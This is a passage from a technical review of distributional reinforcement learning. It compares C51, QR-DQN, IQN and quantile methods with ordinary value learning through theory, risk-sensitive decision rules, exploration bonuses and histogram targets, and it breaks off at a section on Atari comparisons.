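This rules out several explanations in the tabular case. The two learners' mean estimates agree on every run, so they have the same variance across runs, and learning the distribution can't make them less noisy. The action with the highest mean is also the same for both learners, so the distributional learner doesn't choose better actions or flip between actions less often. The chattering argument from 2017 requires less flipping, so it doesn't apply here.

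The result extends to some learners that generalize across states. A *linear* learner describes each state and action by a list of numbers, the features $\phi$, and estimates the value as a weighted sum of them. In the distributional version, the weighted sums give the cumulative probabilities $F(z_i)$, the probability that the return is at most $z_i$. If the $K$ atoms are 1 apart and the probabilities add up to 1, the mean is

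$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = z_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} F(z_i)$$

A gradient step on the squared error in $F(z_i)$ changes the predicted $F(z_i)$ for any other state-action pair, with features $\phi'$, by $\alpha$ times the error times $\phi^\top\phi'$. Summing over the atoms shows that the mean changes by $\alpha$ times the error in the mean times $\phi^\top\phi'$, exactly as in ordinary linear learning.

The linear result requires evenly spaced atoms, predicted probabilities that add up to 1 (though some may be negative), and a gradient taken with respect to the cumulative probabilities. Using the gradient for the individual probabilities breaks the equivalence. Suppose the atoms are 0, 1 and 2, the prediction is ⅓ for each, and the target is ½, 0 and ½. Both means are 1, so an ordinary learner would change nothing. The gradient step lowers only the middle probability, by $\alpha/3$. The total is then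 less than 1, and the computed mean drops to $1 - \alpha/3$.

The linear result also weakens the argument from state aliasing, because it holds for any features, even ones that are identical for two different states. In that case, a distributional learner could represent both possible futures, as C51 did in Pong, but its mean would be no steadier than the ordinary estimate. If aliasing explains part of C51's advantage, the network or the cross-entropy loss must also contribute.

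Linear function approximation can even favour the ordinary method. Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation*, proved that a linear distributional learner converges if its loss also penalizes outputs that don't add up to 1. They also proved that the squared error of its mean, relative to the true value, is at most $k$ times the squared error of the distribution, where $k$ is the number of atoms. For ordinary learning, the constant is 1. The factor for errors that accumulate through bootstrapping is also larger, at $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ compared with $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ for ordinary learning. For $\gamma = 0.99$, these are 10 and about 7.

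The paper calls this comparison "slightly misleading" because the range of returns in its setup grows with the number of atoms. With a fixed range, the error of the distribution can be up to $k$ times smaller, which would cancel the factor $k$. The paper still predicts that a method that models more things will suffer more when its model is wrong. The two means are equal under the conditions of the equivalence result, so the weaker guarantee matters mainly when the outputs don't add up to 1.

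### What changes with a neural network

Lyle and colleagues also constructed a nonlinear example in which the two learners' means differ after one step. The atoms are −1, 0 and 1. The distributional learner assigns each a probability of ⅓, and the target is a certain return of 0. Both means are 0, so an ordinary learner changes nothing. The distributional learner moves probability from −1 and 1 to 0, but it takes more from 1 because it computes each cumulative probability with a sigmoid function that has its own weight and input, and one input is twice as large as the other. The probability of −1 falls to 0.317, that of 1 falls to 0.271, and the mean moves to about −0.05.

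C51's softmax and cross-entropy can also move the predicted mean away from a target mean it already matches. Suppose the atoms are 0, 1 and 2, the predicted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target probabilities are 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Both means are 0.5, but a gradient step of size 1 on the three logits moves the predicted mean to 0.44. These two examples prove that a nonlinear distributional learner can behave differently, but they aren't a reason to expect it to do better.

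To find out whether it does, Lyle and colleagues compared the methods on two small control tasks: Acrobot and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They first used fixed Fourier features, which are cosine-type functions of the state, and trained only the output layer. They tested three kinds of learner and tuned the step size for each:

- a version of DQN, trained with squared error
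- a version of C51, with softmax and cross-entropy
- S51, which predicts a distribution without a softmax and minimizes the squared difference between cumulative probabilities

With 624 features on CartPole, the DQN version learned faster than both C51 and S51, and its lead was larger on Acrobot. The version of S51 that used the gradient for individual probabilities did much worse than the rest. With fewer features (80 on CartPole), DQN still coped, but the distributional methods did poorly. According to the linear result, S51 should have matched DQN. Lyle and colleagues attribute the gap to S51's initial predictions, which did not add up to 1.

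They then replaced the fixed features with a two-layer network and trained all of it. C51 generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same score on CartPole. S51 did worse, and on Acrobot it scored far below the others. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefits come mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers and from the softmax.

That conclusion fits the results, but it rests on only two tasks, and in Obando-Ceron and Castro's later study C51's distribution could hurt on Acrobot even with a neural network. The softmax also mattered less in Atari. In their 2019 paper, Bellemare and colleagues tested S51 on five games, where it scored higher than DQN and matched C51 in three. A distributional agent can therefore do well on Atari games without softmax or cross-entropy. But the DQN scores came from the 2017 paper, so they don't show how much of S51's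 lead came from the distribution.

### Quantile learning in noisy problems

In the equivalence proofs, a larger gap between prediction and target produces a proportionally larger change. Quantile learning uses only the sign of the gap, so the proofs don't cover it, even in a table. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, studied this case. Their learner keeps $m$ quantile estimates $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ for each state, as QR-DQN does for each action, and updates them by

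$$\theta_i(s) \leftarrow \theta_i(s) + \alpha\left(\tau_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[r + \gamma\theta_j(s') < \theta_i(s)\big]\right)$$

The sum divided by $m$ is the fraction of targets that lie below the current estimate. The value estimate is the average of the quantiles.

They compared quantile learning with ordinary tabular temporal-difference learning on nine small problems, which combined three kinds of transition (a fixed cycle and two random structures) with three kinds of reward (fixed, Gaussian and exponential). They ran each method for 1,000 updates and repeated every run 1,000 times. With 128 quantiles and the best learning rate for each method, quantile learning estimated the mean more accurately in all the problems with random transitions, even when the rewards were fixed. In the fully deterministic problem, ordinary temporal-difference learning was far more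 accurate.

Quantile learning responds much less than ordinary learning to a single extreme outcome. Suppose the estimate is 5, the learning rate is 0.1, and every target is 105. Ordinary learning raises the estimate by 10. Quantile learning raises quantile $i$ by $0.1\tau_i$, so the average rises by only 0.05. This small step prevents a large error if 105 was a rare accident, but if 105 is the true value, quantile learning needs at least 2,000 such steps to reach it. Ordinary learning with a learning rate of 1 needs one. In practice, quantile learning can use larger learning rates than ordinary learning in noisy problems, which reduces this disadvantage. Quantile learning's advantage was especially large when the rewards had infinite variance.

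As in QR-DQN, the average of a few quantiles can miss the true mean, and bootstrapping compounds the error. Rowland and colleagues proved that, for rewards between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the final value estimates are off by at most

$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{2m(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and 128 quantiles, this is about 0.39, where values can reach 10. In the experiments, 16 quantiles worked about as well as 128, while a single quantile did worse than ordinary learning on several problems.

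Some of the most direct evidence that learning the distribution of the whole return can improve an estimate of the mean comes from an experiment by Rowland and colleagues. They tested whether small, bounded steps could explain the whole benefit by building a variant that kept the quantile updates but replaced the next state's quantiles with their average, so its estimates described the randomness of only one step. The variant generally did worse than full quantile learning, and in several noisy problems it did worse than ordinary learning too. On the fixed cycle with Gaussian rewards, neither quantile method has any long-run bias, so the gap must come from noisier updates. The variant's updates often had several times the variance of those in full quantile learning.

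It is less clear how much of the benefit this explains in the deterministic Atari benchmark, since quantile learning did worst in tabular tasks with no randomness. A network's targets are noisy even in a deterministic game, so some of the benefit could carry over. QR-DQN's Huber loss also complicates the comparison, because its updates depend on the size of small errors.

### Faster learning when costs are low

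Other researchers have studied how quickly a learner finds a good policy. They usually count costs instead of rewards and scale the total cost of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. *Regret* is the extra cost that a learner pays over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. For standard methods the guarantee grows like $\sqrt{K}$. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, proved a *small-loss bound* for a method that learns the distribution of costs. Leaving out factors for the size of the problem, it is

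$$\text{regret} \lesssim \sqrt{K V^*} + \log K$$

where $V^*$ is the average cost of the best policy. With 10,000 episodes, $\sqrt{K}$ is 100. If the best policy has an average cost of 0.01, the two terms of the new bound are 10 and about 9. If the best policy costs nothing, only the logarithm remains.

Low costs help because they are also predictable. A cost between 0 and 1 that averages close to 0 must be close to 0 nearly every time, and its variance can't exceed its mean. A few samples are then enough to estimate it well, provided the learner gives this quiet data enough weight. Squared error doesn't do so, because it penalizes an error of a given size equally in quiet and noisy situations. The alternative is the *log loss*, a cross-entropy for a single number. For a prediction $f$ and an observed cost $y$ it is

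$$-y \ln f - (1-y)\ln(1-f)$$

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with an example that they adapted from Foster and Krishnamurthy. Suppose there are 10,000 samples. One situation is common, and a rare one appears on average once. In the common situation action 1 costs almost nothing (0.0000125 on average) and action 2 costs 0.00125. In the rare situation action 1 costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose between two sets of predictions for action 1. The accurate set is 0.0000125 and 0.5. The inaccurate set is 0.0025 and 0. If the rare situation occurs once and every observed cost of action 1 happens to be 0, the totals are:

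| Predictions | Total squared error | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Inaccurate | 0.06 | 25.0 |

Squared error selects the inaccurate set because, once squared, one error of 0.5 outweighs 9,999 errors of 0.0025. The learner then predicts a higher cost for action 1 than for action 2 in the common situation and picks the wrong action. Its average cost is about 20 times the lowest possible. Log loss leads to the right choice. Wang, Kallus and Sun prove that squared error fails in this way with probability at least 10% for every sample size above 400.

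Log loss needs only one output, so this example involves no learned distribution. In *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that log loss also helps without a learned distribution when learning from a fixed dataset over many steps. They replaced squared error with log loss in a standard method that repeatedly fits a value function to bootstrapped targets. With $n$ samples, the gap to the best policy then shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{V^*/n} + 1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for squared error. They also argue that the small-loss bound in the 2023 proof came from log loss and a cautious choice among plausible models, and didn't need the distributional update. Kaiwen Wang and Nathan Kallus co-wrote both papers, which gives this reinterpretation more weight.

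Ayoub and colleagues tested the prediction on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to reach a hilltop within 800 steps. The cost is 1 for failure and 0 for success, so the best policy has zero cost. They collected up to 30,000 attempts by a random policy, and log loss produced a near-optimal policy even when only one attempt had succeeded. Squared error needed more successes and more data. Log loss also needed less data than squared error to balance an inverted pendulum. With deep networks, log loss matched C51 on one Atari game but not on another.

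Some evidence suggests that learning the distribution helps in practice. For *contextual bandits*, one-step problems in which an action has no later consequences, the 2023 method has a guarantee similar to that of an earlier method using log loss on a single number. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that learning the distribution worked better on three real-world tasks, a difference their theory doesn't explain.

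### Faster learning when outcomes vary little

A small-loss bound offers little help if the best action always has a loss of exactly 0.5, even though one observation reveals that loss. In *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024) proved *second-order bounds*, which use the variance of the loss instead of its mean. In a contextual bandit, the main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of the summed variances of the chosen actions. If losses are deterministic, this term disappears and the regret grows only logarithmically. Variance can't exceed the mean for losses between 0 and 1, so a second-order bound also implies a small-loss bound.

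The proof relies on a simple relation between distributions and their means. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ on the range from 0 to 1, Wang, Kallus and Sun state it as

$$|\bar p - \bar q| \le 6\,\sigma(p)\,h(p,q) + 8\,h(p,q)^2$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the means, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of $p$, and $h$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two distributions are. *Maximum likelihood* picks the distribution that makes the observed costs most probable, and it makes $h^2$ shrink like $1/n$. The error in the mean therefore shrinks like $\sigma/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. When the outcomes hardly vary, the first term is negligible and the second falls quickly.

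It is less settled whether this requires learning a distribution. Wang, Kallus and Sun give an example in which log loss fails to benefit from low variance. Action 2 always costs 0.5, and action 1 costs 0 or 1, with a mean slightly above 0.5. In an unlucky sample, the hypothesis that both means are 0.5 can have a lower log loss than the true one, and the learner may then pick action 1. They say the example doesn't apply when the learner models full distributions. But action 1's costs are only 0 or 1, so a maximum-likelihood learner choosing between the same two hypotheses would compute the same likelihoods and could make the same mistake. Their basic second-order guarantee still holds because it also depends on the variance of the action the learner picks, which is high here.

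Other methods obtain second-order bounds by learning only means. *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation* (2024) does so with a least-squares method that filters the data by uncertainty. According to Wang, Kallus and Sun, *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?* (2024) reaches a similar bound. For problems with many steps, researchers had already proved variance-dependent bounds for tabular and some linear models, often by giving noisy observations less weight. The distributional proof is simpler and covers a wider range of models, but it needs a stronger assumption. Applying the distributional Bellman update to any distribution in the learner's candidate set must give a distribution that is also in the set, whereas ordinary methods need this only for means.

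### Why the results are compatible

The equivalence results and the favourable bounds apply to different learners. Ayoub and colleagues point out that squared error and log loss are both minimised by predicting the average observed outcome. A table can match that average in every state, so both losses give the same predictions. The predictions differ when the learner is limited to a restricted set of functions and must accept an error in one state to reduce it in another. The linear learners of Lyle and colleagues do face such trade-offs, but their loss on cumulative probabilities resolves them in the same way as squared error.

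| Result | Learner | What the gain requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lyle and colleagues | Table or linear features, squared error on cumulative probabilities | No gain, because the means are equal |
| Rowland and colleagues | Table, quantile updates | Quantile updates and, judging by the variant, the full return distribution |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Restricted functions, log loss on one number | Only the loss |
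| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Restricted distributions, maximum likelihood | Only the loss, according to Ayoub and colleagues |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Restricted distributions, maximum likelihood | The distribution in the general multi-step proof; means are enough for contextual bandits |

Quantile learning helps most in noisy problems, while the benefit shown by second-order bounds is largest in low-noise ones, because the two results concern different settings. With a table of separate values for each state, ordinary learning already handles a deterministic problem almost perfectly, so quantile learning can help only where there is noise. With a restricted set of functions, noise in one state can spoil the estimates in another, and a suitable loss protects the estimates in low-noise states. Wang and colleagues also caution that steadier quantile updates don't by themselves imply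 lower regret.

Neither set of results describes C51 itself. Many of the multi-step bounds apply to algorithms that search through all plausible models for the most optimistic or pessimistic one, which is computationally infeasible for large problems. They also treat the set of available functions as given, but a deep network changes its features as it learns, so these proofs can't be used to test the auxiliary-task explanation.

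## Experiments that let the agent act on risk

C51, QR-DQN and the benchmarked IQN all chose moves by their estimated mean return, so a preference for or against risk can't explain their scores. A distributional agent might still explore better than DQN, even though it doesn't use the spread of returns to choose moves. The distributional loss changes the estimated means during training, and those means determine which moves the agent tries and therefore what data it learns from.

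Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the distributional loss itself promotes exploration. They write the target distribution as a mixture of a spike at its mean and a remainder that holds the rest of its shape. The cross-entropy loss then splits into one term that fits the mean, much as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and another that pulls the prediction towards the remainder. They attribute the exploration to the second term, which they compare to the entropy bonus that other algorithms use to reward an agent for keeping its actions varied. Their experiments on Atari games and simulated robots suggest that this term raises scores, but the gain could come from better value estimates as easily as from better exploration.

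*QUOTA* (Zhang, Mavrin and colleagues, 2018) tests this more directly with two small problems in which an agent must walk left along a chain of states to reach a reward of 10. In one chain, each step left gives a random reward that averages 0, while moving up ends the episode with nothing. Until the agent first reaches the end, both moves have an expected return of 0, so the mean gives it no reason to go left. In the other chain, each step left gives a reward of −0.1, and moving up ends the episode with a random reward that averages 0, so the mean favours moving up until the agent has reached the end.

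Quantile learning explored poorly in both chains when the agent acted on the mean, and so did ordinary Q-learning. Acting on a high quantile worked best in the first chain and badly in the second, and acting on a low quantile did the reverse. These results show that learning a distribution need not improve exploration. They don't rule out an effect in neural networks, because Zhang and colleagues used a table and designed the chains so that acting on the mean would fail. Quantile learning can also help without improving exploration. In Rowland and colleagues' tabular experiments, it improved estimates of the mean although the learner chose no actions.

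### Distortion risk measures

To act on risk, an agent needs a rule other than the mean for turning a distribution into one number. A utility function such as the square root changes the payoffs before averaging them. A *distortion risk measure* leaves the payoffs alone and changes how much weight each quantile gets. If $Z_\tau(s,a)$ is the quantile of the return at fraction $\tau$, the distorted average is

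$$Q_\beta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim U([0,1])}\big[ Z_{\beta(\tau)}(s,a) \big]$$

where $\beta$ maps each fraction to another fraction between 0 and 1. With $\beta(\tau) = \tau$ this is the ordinary mean. With $\beta(\tau) = \eta\tau$, only fractions between 0 and $\eta$ occur, and the result is CVaR at level $\eta$, the average of the worst share $\eta$ of outcomes.

Suppose that an agent has learned five equally likely returns for each of two actions:

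| | Action C | Action D |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 0, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 4.2 |
| CVaR(0.4) | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 | (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5 |
| CVaR(0.5) | (0 + 4 + ½ × 5) / 2.5 = 2.6 | (3 + 4 + ½ × 4) / 2.5 = 3.6 |

The mean favours C, and both versions of CVaR favour D. At level 0.5, the worst half of five outcomes is two and a half outcomes, so the third-worst gets half weight.

Designers can also combine the mean and the tail. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, score each action by $\alpha$ times its mean plus $(1-\alpha)$ times a measure of its tail, such as CVaR. With CVaR(0.4), this rule picks D until $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.65.

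For IQN, the change is simple because the network takes $\tau$ as an input. To choose a move by CVaR(0.1), the agent draws its 32 fractions from the range 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1. Other distortions reweight the whole range. Wang's, for example, is $\beta(\tau) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \eta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\eta = 1.5$, it turns the fraction 0.5 into 0.93, so the agent gives most weight to good outcomes and seeks risk. A negative $\eta$ makes the agent cautious.

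### IQN's experiment on six games

Dabney and colleagues trained IQN with several risk-sensitive rules for choosing actions on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. They reported ordinary average scores for every version, so consistency did not count in a cautious agent's favor.

Two risk-averse versions did much better than the standard agent on Asterix and Assault. The more cautious one, CVaR(0.1), did somewhat worse on Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking version, Wang(1.5), never beat the standard agent and did significantly worse on three of the six games. A distortion fitted to human choices, which gives less weight to both extremes, performed almost the same as acting on the mean. Dabney and colleagues had expected the risk-seeking agent to explore more strongly, and they note that the differences did not always match their expectations.

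They leave the reason for the gains open but suggest that caution might work as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which in many games brings more reward. If so, the cautious agents' episodes should be longer while their score per minute of play stays about the same. Giving the standard agent a small bonus for each frame it survives should also help it catch up.

Caution could also have helped by reducing the overestimation that comes from picking the highest of several noisy means. An agent that picks the next action by CVaR compares actions by their low quantiles but still uses the chosen action's full distribution as its target, so less of the error may carry over into the target. Adding double Q-learning to both agents would show whether the gap between them narrows.

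*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022) gives another reason why caution might raise average reward. In six simulated safety tasks, moderately pessimistic training reduced costs and increased total reward when there was no limit on costs. The paper attributes this to better exploration and a continuing focus on situations the agent handles badly.

The IQN experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule. The distorted rule selects both the agent's moves and the next action $a^*$ in the bootstrapped targets, so each version collected different data and learned the returns of a different policy. Dabney and colleagues also used the same six games on which they had compared network designs. The results show that caution can raise average scores in some games, which is a separate finding from the standard agent's lead over DQN.

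### One network, two decision rules

An experiment in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator, kept the trained network the same. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, trained one quantile-based driver, then tested it for 1,000 episodes choosing actions by the mean and for 1,000 choosing them by the 10% quantile. They reported the average distance between infractions of each kind. Dividing the total distance by these figures gives approximate counts:

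| | Acting on the mean | Acting on the 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 98.7 km | 104.7 km |
| Driving in the opposite lane | 73 | 23 |
| Collisions with static objects | 28 | 0 |
| Collisions with cars | 64 | 150 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6 | 2 |
| Average impact of collisions with cars | 1,079 | 497 |

Mavrin and colleagues conclude that the cautious rule made driving significantly safer on almost every measure. The rule clearly changed the driver's behaviour, but the total number of infractions was nearly the same, at about 171 and 175. The reward function subtracted 1 for every infraction regardless of kind, so the cautious driver gained little by that standard. It did better on the kind and force of its accidents, which the reward ignored. However, the difference in pedestrian collisions is based on only eight events.

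### Exploration bonuses from the spread

The driver came from a study of exploration. Most agents in the DQN family explore by occasionally making a random move. Mavrin and colleagues removed the random moves from QR-DQN and added a bonus to each action's estimated mean:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \Big( Q(s,a') + c_t\,\sigma_+(s,a') \Big), \qquad c_t = 50\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}$$

Here $\sigma_+$ measures how far the upper half of the quantiles extends above the median. It leaves out the lower half because an action is worth trying if it may turn out better than expected. The weight $c_t$ falls from about 4.2 after 1,000 steps to 0.06 after 10 million.

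The experiments covered 49 Atari games, with three runs of 40 million frames per game. Over all of training, the method collected 483% more reward than QR-DQN on average, and it beat QR-DQN in 12 of 14 games that are hard to explore. A few games with very large gains can dominate an average of percentages, but the median human-normalized score also improved significantly. In CARLA, the method reached near-optimal safety rewards twice as fast as QR-DQN.

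QR-DQN also learns a distribution, so these gains came from using the distribution's spread. They are not evidence about why C51 or QR-DQN beat DQN. In CARLA, QR-DQN performed only about as well as DQN, so learning the distribution brought no visible benefit there until the agent used it to explore.

One objection to this kind of bonus is that exploration should target epistemic uncertainty, while the return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty. Mavrin and colleagues show the problem with ten slot machines whose payoffs are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the best machine and 5 for the others. With a constant bonus for spread, the agent keeps choosing the noisy machines long after it has learned what they pay.

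The argument for this bonus is that the spread of a distribution still in training reflects both incomplete learning and true randomness. If an action always pays 3, any spread among its quantiles comes from incomplete learning and disappears with more data. The falling weight $c_t$ is meant to match the rate at which the spread from incomplete learning shrinks, so that little of the bonus remains when only true randomness is left. The falling weight fixed the slot-machine problem, and a constant weight made the agent much worse on the Atari game Venture. But $c_t$ depends only on how long the agent has trained, so a part of the game that the agent first reaches after 10 million steps gets almost no bonus, even though the agent knows nothing about it.

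### Separating noise from ignorance

Later agents measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a quantile network $M$ output layers, or heads, with different random starting weights and different training batches. If $\theta_{ij}$ is head $i$'s estimate of quantile $j$, and $\bar\theta_j$ is the average over heads, then

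$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij} - \bar\theta_j\big)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\bar\theta_j - Q\big)^2$$

where $Q$ is the overall mean. Disagreement between heads about the same quantile counts as epistemic, and spread across the averaged quantiles counts as aleatoric.

If a gamble pays 0 or 2.2 with equal probability, two heads with two quantiles each will both predict 0 and 2.2 after many rounds. The epistemic part is then 0 and the aleatoric part is 1.21. After only a few lucky rounds, one head might predict 0 and 2.2 while the other predicts 2.2 and 2.2, which makes the epistemic part about 0.61 and the aleatoric part about 0.30. An agent that explores according to the epistemic part would try the gamble at this stage and stop exploring it once the heads agree.

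Jiang and colleagues tested this on Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, where agents must play levels they haven't seen. Their agent reached almost three times the median score of QR-DQN over five runs. It also used a different bonus weight for each parallel copy of the agent, and removing either this or the epistemic bonus lowered the score. Exploring according to total uncertainty did significantly worse than using the epistemic part alone. In Crafter, another environment with generated worlds, they took a Rainbow agent, which already learned a return distribution, and changed only how it explored. Its score rose from 4.3% to 11.7%.

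*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) adjusted the agent's risk level at every step, making it more cautious in less familiar situations. In simulated locomotion tasks, this cut failures by up to a factor of seven compared with agents that ignored risk or used a fixed risk level.

### When risk is the objective

In the Atari experiments, caution was useful only if it raised the average score. In safety-critical work, a designer may accept a lower average to avoid rare disasters. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, give the example of a self-driving car that shortens its mean travel time by accepting a small probability of collision. A designer who wants to exclude such a policy needs information about the tail, however well the agent estimates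 the mean. For a similar reason, a developer might look beyond the average score to keep a chatbot from giving answers that a minority of readers would hate.

In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) added a CVaR term to the objective of a quantile-based agent that steers a simulated robot among moving obstacles. The agent reached its goal more often and collided less than risk-neutral agents. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) describes an agent that maximizes ordinary expected reward but must keep the CVaR of another quantity, such as velocity, below a limit.

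Replacing the mean with CVaR at each step, as IQN does, doesn't generally maximize the CVaR of the whole episode. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that such agents learn a policy that is optimal neither for the whole episode's CVaR nor for a version that reapplies the risk measure at every step. The best action for the whole episode can depend on the rewards so far, because CVaR penalizes only the shortfall below a cutoff that separates the worst outcomes from the rest. Suppose the cutoff is 5 and the last choice is between a certain 1 and a gamble with equal odds of 0 or 2.2. An agent that has collected 4 should take the certain 1, which leaves no shortfall. An agent that has collected 2.8 should gamble, because the certain 1 leaves a shortfall of 1.2 and the gamble leaves 1.1 on average. IQN's cautious rule ignores past rewards, so it makes the same choice in both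 cases.

The remedy is to include a running total of past rewards in the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues call this total the *stock* in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). They prove that distributional methods can optimize many objectives, including CVaR, when the state includes the stock. They added it to QR-DQN and trained a single agent that could aim for different final scores in Pong. An earlier method of this kind gave the agent no signal until the end of the episode. Muni and colleagues instead reward each step for the amount by which it reduces the shortfall. Ignoring discounting, an agent that is 5 short and collects 2 gets a reward of 2. If it then collects 4, it gets only 3, because anything beyond the shortfall doesn't matter for CVaR.

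Caution can also prevent an agent from finding the safe solution. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied a maze with a short and a long route and a cost limit of 5. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 15% of episodes. Its average cost of 4.7 is within the limit, but its worst cases are far above it. The long route always costs 4. A risk-neutral agent took the short route in all ten runs. An existing risk-averse agent, WCSAC, learned the long route in only 60% of runs. In the rest, it got stuck and took neither route.

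McCarthy and colleagues suspect that WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long route and never explored it enough to correct the estimate. Their agent, ORAC, explores where its several cost estimates disagree, but still evaluates each route by its worst outcomes. It found the long route in every run. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) had already combined optimism with a CVaR objective, and noted that IQN's risk-averse training didn't address exploration.

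McCarthy and colleagues also compared the three agents on PointGoal1, a navigation task, and CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use with random power cuts. CVaR here is the average cost over the worst 50% of episodes in PointGoal1 and the worst 5% in CityLearn.

| Task and cost limit | Agent | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | Risk-neutral | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
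| | WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| | ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| CityLearn, limit 720 | Risk-neutral | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| | WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| | ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

The risk-neutral agent earned the most reward in both tasks, but only the cautious agents stayed within the cost limit. ORAC gave up less than 3% of the reward in PointGoal1 and much more in CityLearn. These differences somewhat overstate how much reward is lost to caution, because the risk-neutral agent was also supposed to keep its average cost within the limit, and some of its extra reward came from exceeding it in both tasks.

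## Experiments that change the loss and keep the expected value

Apart from the optimizer, C51 differed from DQN mainly in learning a return distribution and training with cross-entropy. Researchers can separate the effects of these two changes by keeping C51's output layer and cross-entropy loss but building each training target from a single number, the bootstrapped expected return that DQN would use. Any remaining advantage over DQN can't come from learning the spread of returns.

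### Turning a number into a histogram

In the earlier example with atoms at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the target mean was 1.9. A *two-hot* target splits the probability between the two atoms on either side of this number so that the mean comes out right. If the target $y$ lies between atoms $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$, the probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{z_{i+1} - y}{z_{i+1} - z_i}, \qquad p_{i+1} = \frac{y - z_i}{z_{i+1} - z_i}$$

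and every other atom gets 0. For 1.9, atom 1 gets 0.1 and atom 2 gets 0.9. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother and colleagues print the two fractions the wrong way round, which would give a mean of 1.1.

HL-Gauss, which Imani and White proposed in 2018 for ordinary regression, centres a normal curve on the target. Each atom gets the area under the curve within the bin around it. For bins of width $w$ and a curve with standard deviation $\sigma$,

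$$p_i \propto \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i + w/2 - y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i - w/2 - y}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Farebrother and colleagues usually set $\sigma$ to 0.75 bin widths, which spreads most of the probability over about six atoms. The three kinds of target for the example are:

| Target | Atom 0 | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Atom 4 | Mean | Variance |
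|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.030 | 0.266 | 0.492 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| C51 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.89 |

C51's target is wide because the return could be 1 or 2.8. The HL-Gauss target is also wide, but its designer chose that width, so the target would look the same even if the return were certain to be 1.9.

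HL-Gauss also accounts for the order of the atoms. Suppose the target is exactly 1. With two-hot, a network that puts nearly all its probability on atom 2 can get the same loss as one that puts it on atom 4, because the loss depends only on the probability on atom 1. With HL-Gauss, on a long grid with the usual $\sigma$, targets one bin apart share about half of their probability and targets three bins apart share about 5%, so a near miss gets a smaller loss than a large error.

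The smoothing shifts the mean for targets near the ends of the range, because part of the curve falls outside it. In the five-atom example, a target of 4 would produce a histogram with a mean of about 3.6. Designers therefore need to choose a range somewhat wider than the returns they expect.

### The comparison on Atari

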